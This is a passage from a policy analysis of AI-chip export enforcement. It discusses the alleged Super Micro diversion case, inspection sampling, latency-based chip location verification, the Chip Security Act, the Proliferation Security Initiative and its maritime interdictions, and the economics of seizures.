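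Between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China in this way. At about $280,000 each, the price in the Earthmade order, that would be some 1,800 servers, or perhaps 1,000 if they were newer models at twice the price. Prosecutors did not say how much of the $2.5 billion reached China in total.

Super Micro had several chances to stop the sales. Before approving them, it asked who would use the servers, and the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly answered with false records naming Company-1 as the user. This check depended on information from the people who wanted the sales, including a senior vice-president who sat on the board.

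The compliance team noticed that Company-1 was buying more and more. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, the team put holds on shipments and started audits, but Liaw and Chang took steps to have the holds lifted. If the allegation is true, the team identified the right customer, but the holds failed because people with an interest in the sale could get them removed.

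Company-1 also had to show that it had room for the machines, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases for data-centre space. As with the Thai order, it would have been better to check the electricity supply. $2.5 billion buys roughly 5,000 to 9,000 servers, depending on the price, and at 10 kilowatts each they would need 50 to 90 megawatts.

Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working copies, at the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its purchases. Some of them were in a rented warehouse that Super Micro audited in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China. Chang allegedly worked with Company-1 to control what the auditors could see and arranged for a "friendly" auditor, whose inspection would add very little assurance beyond the paperwork.

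The Commerce Department carried out its own post-shipment verification in December 2025. Prosecutors say that before the inspection, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, and repacked them in Super Micro packaging. An officer comparing the stickers with an invoice could have found that everything matched. Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

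Surveillance cameras had recorded the two men using the hair dryer, and the Justice Department published the pictures. Prosecutors also described encrypted messages about how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to deceive the compliance team. They did not say in their announcement what had prompted the inspection, how they obtained the footage, or whether the officer believed the dummies were real. It is therefore unclear whether the visit failed. A grand jury indicted the three men about three months later.

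Even without footage, the inspectors could have noticed that it was odd for Company-1 to buy billions of dollars' worth of scarce computers and supposedly keep large numbers of them in boxes. AI chips lose value as faster models appear, so a genuine operator wants to plug them in quickly. A delayed building might explain a few months in storage, but the customer should then be able to show inspectors the building.

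Super Micro, which faces no charges, told reporters that the alleged conduct broke its compliance rules (The Stack, *Super Micro exec arrested for inappropriate hairdryer use*). Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said the defendants had deceived the company too. Liaw left the board, and the independent directors began an investigation that also covers the wider trade compliance programme. The company already had good reason to take compliance seriously, because it had been in trouble over exports before, in a case involving Iran (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*).

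More evidence may come out at Liaw's trial. The court moved it from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026).

### How many servers to inspect

An officer cannot open thousands of boxes in a day but may not need to. Suppose a customer bought 130 servers and has secretly sent 74 of them to China, the numbers alleged in the Keelung case. An officer picks five serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines. The customer passes only if all five happen to be among the 56 that remain:

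(56/130) × (55/129) × (54/128) × (53/127) × (52/126) ≈ 0.013

By checking five servers, the officer would miss the loss only about 1.3 per cent of the time, because more than half of the 130 are gone. A smaller theft is much harder to find. If only 13 are missing, an officer who checks five will miss the loss about 59 per cent of the time, and would have to check 26 to bring that below 5 per cent.

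The calculation assumes that the officer chooses which servers to inspect. If the customer chooses the five instead, it can pass with the other 125 missing. The calculation also assumes that the officer can tell whether a server is real. If the customer has replaced all 74 missing servers with copies that carry the right serial numbers, and every copy passes as real, the officer will find nothing wrong even after inspecting all 130.

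Even a test that catches only some of the copies would help a great deal. A random check of five servers misses the fraud about 75 per cent of the time if each copy has a 90 per cent chance of passing, but about 19 per cent of the time if that chance is 50 per cent. Money for more inspections may therefore be better spent on equipment and training that help officers recognise copies.

The simplest way for the officer to rule out non-working copies is to connect the server to power and have its chips answer a cryptographic challenge. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that is meant to be impossible to extract. The officer's computer sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. The officer should test every chip in the sampled server, because a smuggler could leave the real chassis in place and remove the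 chips.

Electricity and network records give the officer evidence about the whole site. The 130 servers would draw about 1.3 megawatts when fully loaded and the remaining 56 only 0.56, so the difference would show up on the electricity bill. Network records would show working servers exchanging data with their users. These records can mislead, because genuine machines may be idle and a dishonest operator could run other equipment to use up power. But running that equipment for months would cost far more than moving stickers.

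US authorities have also secretly put location trackers in some chip shipments at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in the packaging can show that a pallet went to the wrong port, but it would stay in the empty box if the goods were repackaged, as alleged in the Super Micro case.

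### Locating a chip by its reply time

Khan's suppliers could not check remotely where their goods were after delivery, because a vacuum valve has no secret key or network connection. A steel tube may carry a batch number, but the buyer can cut the number off or machine the tube into something else. A Dutch or German manufacturer would have had to visit Pakistan, and Pakistan was not going to show it the enrichment plant at Kahuta. International inspectors use seals and cameras at declared nuclear sites, mostly to track nuclear material. They do not track every valve from the factory, and Pakistan had not accepted inspections at Kahuta.

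An AI chip, by contrast, can answer a challenge over the internet. A correct answer shows that the chip is genuine but doesn't show where it is. A smuggler could put a dummy in Malaysia, pass the challenge to the real chip in China and send back its signature. Location verification guards against this by also measuring how long the answer takes.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method for a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip cannot be further away than this:

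distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore challenges a chip in Johor, just across the strait in Malaysia, and the reply arrives after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 × 3 ÷ 2 = 300 kilometres away. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres a millisecond, in case part of the route is a radio link. That raises the limit to 450 kilometres and lowers Shenzhen's minimum to about 17 milliseconds, so a 3-millisecond reply still rules out Shenzhen.

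Most errors make a chip look further away than it is. Cables take detours, busy routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If the reply from Johor took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometres of the landmark, which includes Shenzhen. A slow reply would not be evidence of smuggling. The verifier would repeat the test and use the fastest reply, or try a closer landmark. With several landmarks, it can draw a circle around each one and look for the chip where the circles overlap.

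The main advantage of locating a chip by its response time is that a smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. Network tricks alone therefore cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be next door to a landmark server in Singapore. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found the method less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. Satellite signals are also hard to receive inside a data centre, and a chip has no antenna for them.

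The protection fails if somebody extracts a chip's secret key and copies it into a device near the landmark. It can also fail if the verifier allows too much time for computing. If the verifier deducts 10 milliseconds for the signature when the chip needs only two, the extra eight milliseconds would make the chip seem up to 800 kilometres closer than it is.

Estimates of the accuracy of location verification vary. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's figure of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, and the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for compulsory chip tracking, says about 50 miles. Either would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to show that a server had moved between neighbouring data centres in Johor. Such a move could follow a resale, which has needed a licence within Malaysia since November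 2026. Location also cannot distinguish a smuggled H200 in China from a licensed one there.

A smuggler can also keep the chip off the internet. The landmark then gets no reply, which could mean smuggling, a broken server or a secure site that does not allow outside connections. Officials would have to ask the customer and perhaps visit. Missing replies could still help a small inspection staff decide which customers to check first.

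### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has built location verification software for its AI chips. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*, a Reuters report from before the release, described an optional software update that would let customers monitor their chips. It would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. The product is now called Fleet Intelligence, and *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that customers get it free.

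On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) to use the tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. NVIDIA will keep inspecting customers' sites in person.

The requirement covers one important group of buyers, but several of the known schemes might have avoided it. Janford and Earthmade were American companies. A foreign front company could say it wants the servers for its own research and does not rent them out. As Voltgrid News notes, Nvidia has not said when the rule will start, what happens to a neocloud that refuses, or which models it covers. The signed identity check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which include the B200s named in the Super Micro indictment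 but not the H100s and H200s.

Customers, rather than officials, run the tool for an auditor, and Nvidia has not said whether it will share the data with BIS outside audits. If the customer decides when to report, BIS may not learn that a chip is missing until it asks. A customer planning to divert chips has a strong reason to switch the software off, so the tool will be much more useful if a missing report quickly leads to a visit.

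### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location checks a legal requirement. Advanced AI chips would need a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

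Congress has not yet passed the act. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and the Chinese government objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act now has a good chance of becoming law. At a hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China.

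The bill leaves open how companies should check. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and timed signals as the draft's options, and Faisal mentions inventory monitoring. The CSET researchers compared inventory software, several kinds of geolocation, and inspections in person, by post and by video. They found that only physical inspection and timed signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. If BIS accepted a customer's inventory report or signed statement, a company like Company-1 could presumably produce one as easily as a lease.

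Physical inspection is on that list only on the assumption that the inspector does it properly. An inspector who only reads serial numbers could be fooled by the methods alleged in the Super Micro case.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that "of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that others have already demonstrated the method on H100s, and Nvidia's own announcement makes it hard to argue that the basic technology is infeasible. Running it reliably on every exported chip, when customers may try to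 defeat it, is harder, and nobody has yet shown that it can be done.

Nvidia objects on security grounds, arguing that its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The CAIS Action Fund replies that a timed signal gives nobody hidden access and that the bill forbids such features. But under the clause it quotes, the act only does not *require* mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch; the clause does not forbid companies to install them. Any software that answers outside signals also gives attackers something new to probe. Its designers can reduce that risk by limiting it to signing challenges and letting outside experts examine the code.

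The privacy objection applies less to a chip's location than to the other data a tool might collect. An estimate within 20 or 50 miles reveals little about a large building that satellites can already see, and nothing about the data on the chips inside, though a data-centre operator may still not want a foreign government to have a map of its chips. Customers have better reason to worry about a tool that combines location checks with fleet management, because fleet-management software can also record performance and system settings. A separate program that reports only identity and reply times would address much of that concern.

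Location verification looks fairly cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia would need only to update the software built into its chips. A former Intel firmware engineer quoted there did not think this would be much work. CSET simulated more than 10 million combinations of conditions, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. That result strongly supports timed signals over inspections on cost, but a simulation cannot establish how hard smugglers would work to defeat the system.

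Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip's location does not show who is using it or for what. A GPU in Singapore might be running an American company's cloud service or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and more precise timing would not distinguish the two. Supporters can reasonably answer that tracking addresses smuggling and that the rules on remote use need a different check, on the data centre's customers and their contracts. CSET likewise would supplement timed signals with physical visits, mainly to follow up suspicious results.

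## Intercepting cargo in transit

By the time inspectors find that a customer's servers are missing, it is usually too late to recover them, so governments also try to stop goods in transit. Their legal powers depend mostly on where the cargo is. In port, customs officers can open a container under their own country's law. Within the territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from shore, the coastal state has some power over foreign ships but must normally let them pass. On the high seas, a merchant ship is normally subject only to its flag state, the country where it is registered. A navy that suspects a Panamanian freighter of carrying centrifuge parts generally needs Panama's permission to board it there.

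Shipowners can choose which country's flag their ships fly. More than 70 per cent of commercial ships fly the flag of a country other than the owner's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018). Some registries, known as flags of convenience, attract owners with low taxes and light regulation, and a ship can switch between them easily. A government that wants to stop a German company's ship may therefore have to find the right official in Liberia or Belize before the ship reaches port.

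### The *So San*

In December 2002 a Spanish warship, acting on American intelligence, stopped the freighter *So San* on the high seas. Accounts of the ship's flag differ. The Congressional Research Service calls the ship North Korean but says North Korea's registry had no ship of that name. Dunne (2013), in *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, describes a North Korean-owned ship that had a Cambodian flag of convenience but was not flying it. Either way, the Spanish navy could treat the *So San* as stateless, and any navy may board a stateless ship.

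The boarding party found 15 Scud missiles from North Korea under bags of cement, along with warheads and propellant chemicals. Yemen then said it had bought them. The sale was legal, so Spain and the United States had no grounds for keeping the cargo and let the ship go on to Yemen. The Yemeni government reportedly promised not to pass the missiles on or buy any more from North Korea.

Dunne, a former head of counter-proliferation policy at British customs, doubts that even the search was justified. A navy that boards a ship to establish its nationality can check the ship's papers, and has no obvious need to search under the cement.

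### The Proliferation Security Initiative

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in Kraków on 31 May 2003, less than six months after the *So San* affair. Ten other countries joined at the start: Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and the United Kingdom. That September they agreed on a short text, the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (2018) in its current online version, which commits participants to four things:

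1. They will act, alone or together, to stop weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials from moving to or from states and groups "of proliferation concern". The participants involved decide who belongs in that category.
2. They will exchange information quickly, protect each other's secrets and devote people and equipment to the work.
3. They will review their own laws, strengthen them where necessary and try to do the same for international law.
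4. They will take specific actions against suspect cargoes, as far as national and international law allow.

The text lists six such actions:

- Participants will not carry these cargoes or let anyone under their jurisdiction do so.
- They will board and search suspect ships that fly their own flag, on their own initiative or when another state shows good cause.
- They will "seriously consider" letting other states board their ships and seize such cargoes.
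- They will stop suspect ships in their own waters, and may make a search the condition for entering port.
- They will order suspect aircraft crossing their airspace to land for inspection, or refuse them passage in advance.
- They will inspect suspect ships, aircraft and vehicles when smugglers use their ports or airfields for transshipment.

The promises are political and create no new legal powers. A flag state that seriously considers an American request and then refuses it has kept its promise. Dunne concludes that the PSI would not have changed the outcome for the *So San*. Spain would still have needed Cambodia's permission to search the ship and a breach of Cambodian law to seize the missiles. The UN Security Council provided an international basis for such seizures only when it imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and 2009. Even then, Cambodia would have had to write the sanctions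 into its own law.

The United States has filled part of this gap with ship-boarding agreements, in which a flag state agrees in advance to a procedure for searches. It signed 11 between 2004 and 2010, including with Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the three largest registries by tonnage. The flag state typically has two hours to refuse a request to board. These agreements save time, but the right to board a ship doesn't necessarily include the right to seize its cargo.

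Other states still have no right to intercept government ships and aircraft. In summer 2002 a Pakistani military transport plane reportedly collected missile cargo in North Korea, and the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) would not have given anyone the right to stop it. Khan's direct air deliveries to Libya would also have been protected if they travelled on government aircraft.

American diplomats also tried to get a broader mandate from the Security Council. Their early drafts of Resolution 1540 called on states to interdict shipments if necessary. China objected, and the final text calls only for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking".

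The PSI has no secretariat and no budget of its own. Experts from 21 countries plan the exercises, and each government pays for its part from existing funds. For the 2017 financial year, Congress let the Defense Department spend up to $4 million from a larger programme on the PSI. The initiative has lasted for more than 20 years, perhaps partly because membership costs so little, though some early critics doubted that such a loose arrangement would last.

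### Members and recent activity

The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) has 116 names, and members gave the same figure in December 2025. Libya has endorsed the principles, and so have Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which all played a part in Khan's supplies to Libya. China, India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico, Egypt and South Africa are not on the list. Russia joined in 2004 and was still a member of the experts' group in 2018, but it is no longer on the list.

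Members of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) spend much of their time practising. The *APER Joint Statement* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an exercise in and around Tokyo in December 2025 with experts from 26 countries. Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces trained at sea, while Japanese customs officers and police rehearsed a port inspection. Participants also discussed cryptocurrency payments and transfers of technology that involve no physical cargo. New Zealand offered to host the next exercise in 2026. The initiative's *PSI Statements and Press Releases* also records a 2025 exercise in France and regional meetings in the Balkans and the Nordic and Baltic countries.

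Real interdictions are usually less dramatic than the exercises. Boese's *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* summarises five examples that the US government described to foreign officials in May 2008. A European government refused an export licence for coolers that Iran could have used in a heavy-water reactor. A third country stopped steel plates on their way from an Asian company to Iran. Port officials seized American-made test equipment bound for Syria, and an Asian port sent back a rocket-fuel ingredient meant for Iran. In the last case, a country refused to let a Syrian plane cross its airspace on the way to North Korea, and the flight did not take place.

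None of the five involved boarding a ship on the high seas. Dunne considers such boardings among the least likely operations, partly because few countries have a navy capable of them, and says most PSI interdictions happen in port. Interdiction therefore depends on customs officers having the power to open a container and on national law making the shipment an offence.

American officials have given several counts of the PSI's successes. In May 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice cited 11 in nine months. In July 2006 Robert Joseph, then an under secretary of state and an architect of the PSI, cited more than 30 shipments. The Congressional Research Service points out that some of these interdictions might have happened without the PSI, and that a rising number could mean more smuggling or better intelligence. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress,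 asked for proper measures of results in 2006 and was still asking for better ones in 2012.

### The seizure of the *BBC China*

Arms Control Today reports that Joseph singled out only one example from the 30, the *BBC China*. The CIA and its British counterpart, MI6, had been penetrating Khan's network for several years before that ship sailed. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, later wrote that the agency had to resist acting on the first scrap of evidence, because an early raid would have let the rest of the network survive. But waiting also let Khan's suppliers keep working.

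In autumn 2003 the agencies learned that the *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. Stopping the ship would warn Khan, so the Americans first approached President Musharraf of Pakistan. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017) reports that Tenet met Musharraf in a New York hotel on 25 September and showed him centrifuge drawings that Khan had sold. Musharraf replied that he would take care of it.

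The ship passed through the Suez Canal, and the United States reportedly asked its German owners to send it to Taranto, a port in southern Italy. The company cooperated, so no navy had to board the ship by force. The *BBC China* docked at Taranto on 3 October with the consent of the German and Italian governments. Officials removed five 40-foot containers that the ship's papers described as holding "used machine parts". The containers actually held thousands of centrifuge components, most of them from Tahir's Malaysian contract.

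Once the ship was in an Italian port, the authorities no longer faced the problem that had forced the release of the *So San*. They also knew which five containers to look for. The cargo list alone would have given an officer little reason to open them.

Laufer estimates that the parts were enough for 1,000 centrifuges, about half as many as the Malaysian police's count of casings suggests. At least one container still reached Libya, on the same ship, in March 2004. The Libyans warned American officials that other parts of their orders might still turn up.

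### The seizure and Libya's decision to disarm

John Bolton, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, said in 2004 that the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role" in Libya's decision to disarm. The order of events supports a weaker claim. Libya had approached MI6 in March 2003, more than six months before the ship reached Taranto, and said it wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons. Several secret meetings followed. In September Muammar Gaddafi told the CIA's Stephen Kappes that he wanted to "clean the file", but became agitated at the suggestion of inspections.

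On 7 October a British intelligence officer told the Libyans about the seizure and confronted them with evidence of a continuing centrifuge programme. They answered that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. But they also agreed to admit American and British experts, who arrived on 19 October. Tobey calls this a major breakthrough.

Even then the Libyans held back. The experts left at the end of October convinced that the nuclear account was incomplete, and Kappes and a British colleague presented more evidence in late November. Libya did not admit to a nuclear weapons programme until a second visit, in December, when it also showed the visitors weapon-design documents from Khan. American troops captured Saddam Hussein on 13 December, three days before the last round of negotiations in London. Joseph, who led the American side, sensed that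 the capture also weighed on the Libyans.

Other analysts emphasise older pressures. Ray Takeyh, a Middle East specialist at the National Defense University in Washington, credited containment, sanctions and diplomacy. Ploughshares' *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet* argues that Gaddafi needed Western contracts and markets more than he needed the weapons, and notes that American efforts to end the programmes spanned four presidencies. Salama's *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?* points to years of isolation and nine months of secret talks.

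These explanations fit together fairly well. Sanctions and isolation help explain why Libya wanted a deal. The seizure came too late to explain that, but it better explains why Libya stopped resisting visits within days, since the Libyans now knew the other side could catch them in a lie. It's harder to say whether they would have given way a few months later without the seizure.

### Whether it was a PSI operation

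Bush administration officials regularly presented the interception of the *BBC China* as the PSI's great success. Rice, then national security adviser, said in February 2004 that the initiative had "proven its worth" by stopping the shipment. In May 2005 she repeated the claim but wrongly said the cargo had come from North Korea, as Arms Control Wonk (2005) pointed out.

John Wolf, who was assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at the time of the seizure, disagreed. Boese's *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* quotes him as saying that the operation was "separate" from the PSI and came out of earlier efforts to track Khan's network. A foreign official who knew the operation told Boese that it was in the spirit of the PSI but not a PSI operation.

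The administration then softened its position slightly. On 31 May 2005 Rice said only that the PSI had provided the "framework for action". Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, explained that other efforts had contributed and that the PSI had been at an early stage. Stephen Rademaker, another assistant secretary, thought it impossible to say whether an interdiction involving several PSI countries was a PSI interdiction, and considered the question irrelevant.

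In 2008 Joseph and Brendan Melley, a former National Security Council official, again implied that the seizure was a PSI success. Kappes gave the initiative even more credit, telling Tobey that it was "the reason they were able to put that ship into harbor". Joseph and Kappes were closely involved in the secret talks with Libya, so their view deserves some weight, although Joseph was also defending a policy he had helped design. Wolf may have known less about the talks. Tobey names three State Department officials whom Tenet told about them in September 2003, and neither Wolf nor Bolton is among them.

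Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The PSI has no ships, agents or inspectors of its own, so anything it does is also the work of a national government. At a 2008 briefing, one American official counted as a PSI success any case in which "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". The *BBC China* interception meets that standard, but so would nearly any customs search in a member country that happened to find goods bound for such a destination.

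Without the PSI, the CIA and MI6 would still have known about the cargo, because their work on Khan had begun years earlier. The initiative could have helped by making Germany and Italy, both founding members, quicker to agree. But German authorities had already intercepted the aluminium tubes for North Korea a month before Bush's speech in Kraków, so they would probably have cooperated over the *BBC China* too.

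### Operation Gatekeeper

American investigators have intercepted AI chips without needing a flag state's permission. The best-documented case is Operation Gatekeeper, which the U.S. Department of Justice made public in December 2025 in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 4,000 to 6,400 chips. They falsified the shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Hsu and the company received more than $50 million in bank transfers that originated in China.

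Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who were presumed innocent when the department announced the case. Gong owned a technology company in New York. The complaint alleges that his associates bought chips through straw purchasers, who claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers at several American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming a non-existent company, SANDKYAN. The export papers described the goods as generic computer parts, much as the papers for the *BBC China* had described centrifuge components as used machine parts.

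Yuan ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing technology company. He allegedly helped find people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm and agreed that the inspectors should be told not to mention China. After federal officers detained some of the equipment, he allegedly directed discussions about a story meant to get it released.

Investigators made a seizure in Atlanta in February 2025 and used an undercover agent in a New Jersey warehouse. In total, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia technology and cash.

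Officers could act under American law while the goods were still in the United States. Once the goods had left, officers would have needed help from an airline, a shipping company or another government. The Justice Department doesn't say in its account how much of the $160 million worth of chips had already left.

### Whether a PSI for chips could work

*The Proliferation Security Initiative* (National Institute Press, 2009), a monograph by former American officials who helped set up the PSI, discusses whether the initiative could serve as a model for cooperation in other fields. The model would be difficult to apply to AI chips.

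The first difficulty is that GPU servers take up little space for their price. Tahir's contract with the Malaysian workshop was worth about $3.4 million, and its products filled most of five large containers. At the prices in the Earthmade order, $3.4 million would have bought 12 servers, which would fit in a single lorry. A smuggler can send such a cargo by air for a tiny fraction of its price and split it among several flights.

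Air freight also leaves officials little time. The *BBC China* sailed from Dubai round Arabia and through the Suez Canal, so the Americans could telephone the owners and two governments while it was under way. A cargo plane flies from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen in about four hours, mostly over the sea. The two hours a flag state has to respond under a ship-boarding agreement would take up half the flight. PSI members have promised to act against suspect aircraft in their airspace, but few would force a scheduled cargo flight to land because of a dozen servers. In practice, officers would have to find the servers before take-off.

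They would then need a law that allowed them to keep the servers. Almost anyone in Malaysia or Singapore may lawfully own an H100, so finding a crate of them at the airport does not prove an offence. That depends on where the crate is going or whether its papers contain a false statement. Malaysia could use its permit rule and Singapore its fraud law, but a country with no such law might have to release the crate, as Spain released the *So San*.

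Governments also don't agree that shipping AI chips to China is wrong. PSI members could all support stopping a nuclear shipment to North Korea, and the Security Council later required them to. China could veto any similar resolution on AI chips, and the United States licenses some H200 sales to China. Many of the 116 PSI members trade heavily with China and would be reluctant to label it a state of concern in a new initiative aimed at computers.

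The less visible parts of the PSI could still be used against chip smuggling. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the initiative as focusing on law-enforcement cooperation, and stopping chip smuggling takes a lot of it. A small group of governments could exchange the names of suspect buyers and freight agents, keep an officer available at all hours, and agree in advance on how long each may hold a shipment while another checks the licence. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates already have some experience of this through the PSI. Taiwan is not on the list of endorsing states, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it has taken part in interdictions.

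One of the American examples from 2008 is fairly close to a chip case. In February 2007 someone alerted port officials in an unnamed country to American-made equipment bound for Syria, including eight vibration test systems that could be used on missile parts. A foreign company was the middleman. The officials inspected the shipment, seized the equipment and returned it to the United States. Boese cites a UN resolution or a national export rule as the basis for each of the other four cases, but not for this one. But the equipment was meant for missile work, and a government might be less willing to stretch its powers to stop equipment bound for a commercial data centre.

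A chip arrangement would therefore work best among a few transit countries with their own chip rules, and mainly at airports and warehouses. Its members would also depend on good tips, because customs officers cannot open every box labelled as computer parts.

### When seizures make smuggling unprofitable

Customs officers can discourage a smuggler by seizing only some shipments. Suppose a smuggler buys 100 servers at $280,000 each, for $28 million, and can resell them in China for $420,000 each, a markup of 50 per cent. If all 100 arrive, the smuggler makes a profit of $14 million. If officers seize 33, the remaining 67 bring in $28.14 million, which barely covers the purchase, and if they seize one more, the smuggler loses money.

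More generally, let *m* be the markup over cost and *s* the share of goods that officers seize. For every dollar spent on goods, the smuggler expects to get back (1 − *s*)(1 + *m*) dollars. Smuggling breaks even when this equals one dollar, which gives:

*s* = *m* ÷ (1 + *m*)

With a markup of 50 per cent, the break-even seizure rate is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one third. If each seizure also brings fines, legal bills and other penalties worth *f* times the cost of the seized goods, the break-even rate falls to *m* ÷ (1 + *m* + *f*). The last column of the table assumes penalties equal to the cost of the goods.

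| Markup | Break-even seizure rate, goods lost only | Break-even seizure rate, with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 100% | 50% | 33% |
| 200% | 67% | 50% |

The simple formula also leaves out freight, bribes, front companies and the brokers' shares. If these add 10 per cent to the cost of the goods, a smuggler with a 50 per cent markup breaks even at a seizure rate of about 27 per cent, before any penalties. Small traders may stop at a much lower rate. A trader who has borrowed $7.6 million for a single order can go bankrupt after one seizure, even if the trade is profitable on average.

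The formula also leaves out factors that make smuggling harder to deter. It treats the markup as fixed, but the price may rise as officers seize more chips and supply shrinks. A smuggler who loses half the chips can still cover costs if Chinese buyers will pay double. Enforcement would then raise the price for those buyers, and probably reduce how many chips they get, without ending the trade.

The smuggler may not bear the loss either. Chinese money helped fund Hao Global's purchases, and if a buyer pays in advance and accepts the risk of seizure, the smuggler earns a fee even when the goods are seized. In that case, officials have to discourage the buyer, who may care more about training a model on time than about the price. Cost mattered even less to Libya, which was unlikely to give up because it lost a few million dollars' worth of casings.

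Nobody knows the actual seizure rate for chips, and the figures from Operation Gatekeeper don't give a reliable estimate. The $50 million seized is 31 per cent of the $160 million in exports and attempted exports, just below the break-even rate for a 50 per cent markup. But the $50 million includes cash and comes from the whole investigation, while the $160 million covers only what Hsu and others admitted or prosecutors could document. Investigators were also watching this network, whereas the seizure rate for networks they have not found is zero.

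Finally, the calculation includes only the goods, although a seizure can also give investigators documents and names, and give suspects a reason to talk. The five containers at Taranto gave American officials new evidence to present to Musharraf. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, took it to Islamabad three days later, and Khan confessed within four months.

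## Using informants and prosecuting the participants

The CIA and MI6 watched Khan's suppliers for several years before the seizure of the *BBC China*. Investigators who learn of a smuggled shipment can arrest the people behind it at once, which stops those goods but warns the rest of the network. If they wait, they may identify the financiers, factories and other customers, but goods keep reaching the buyer.

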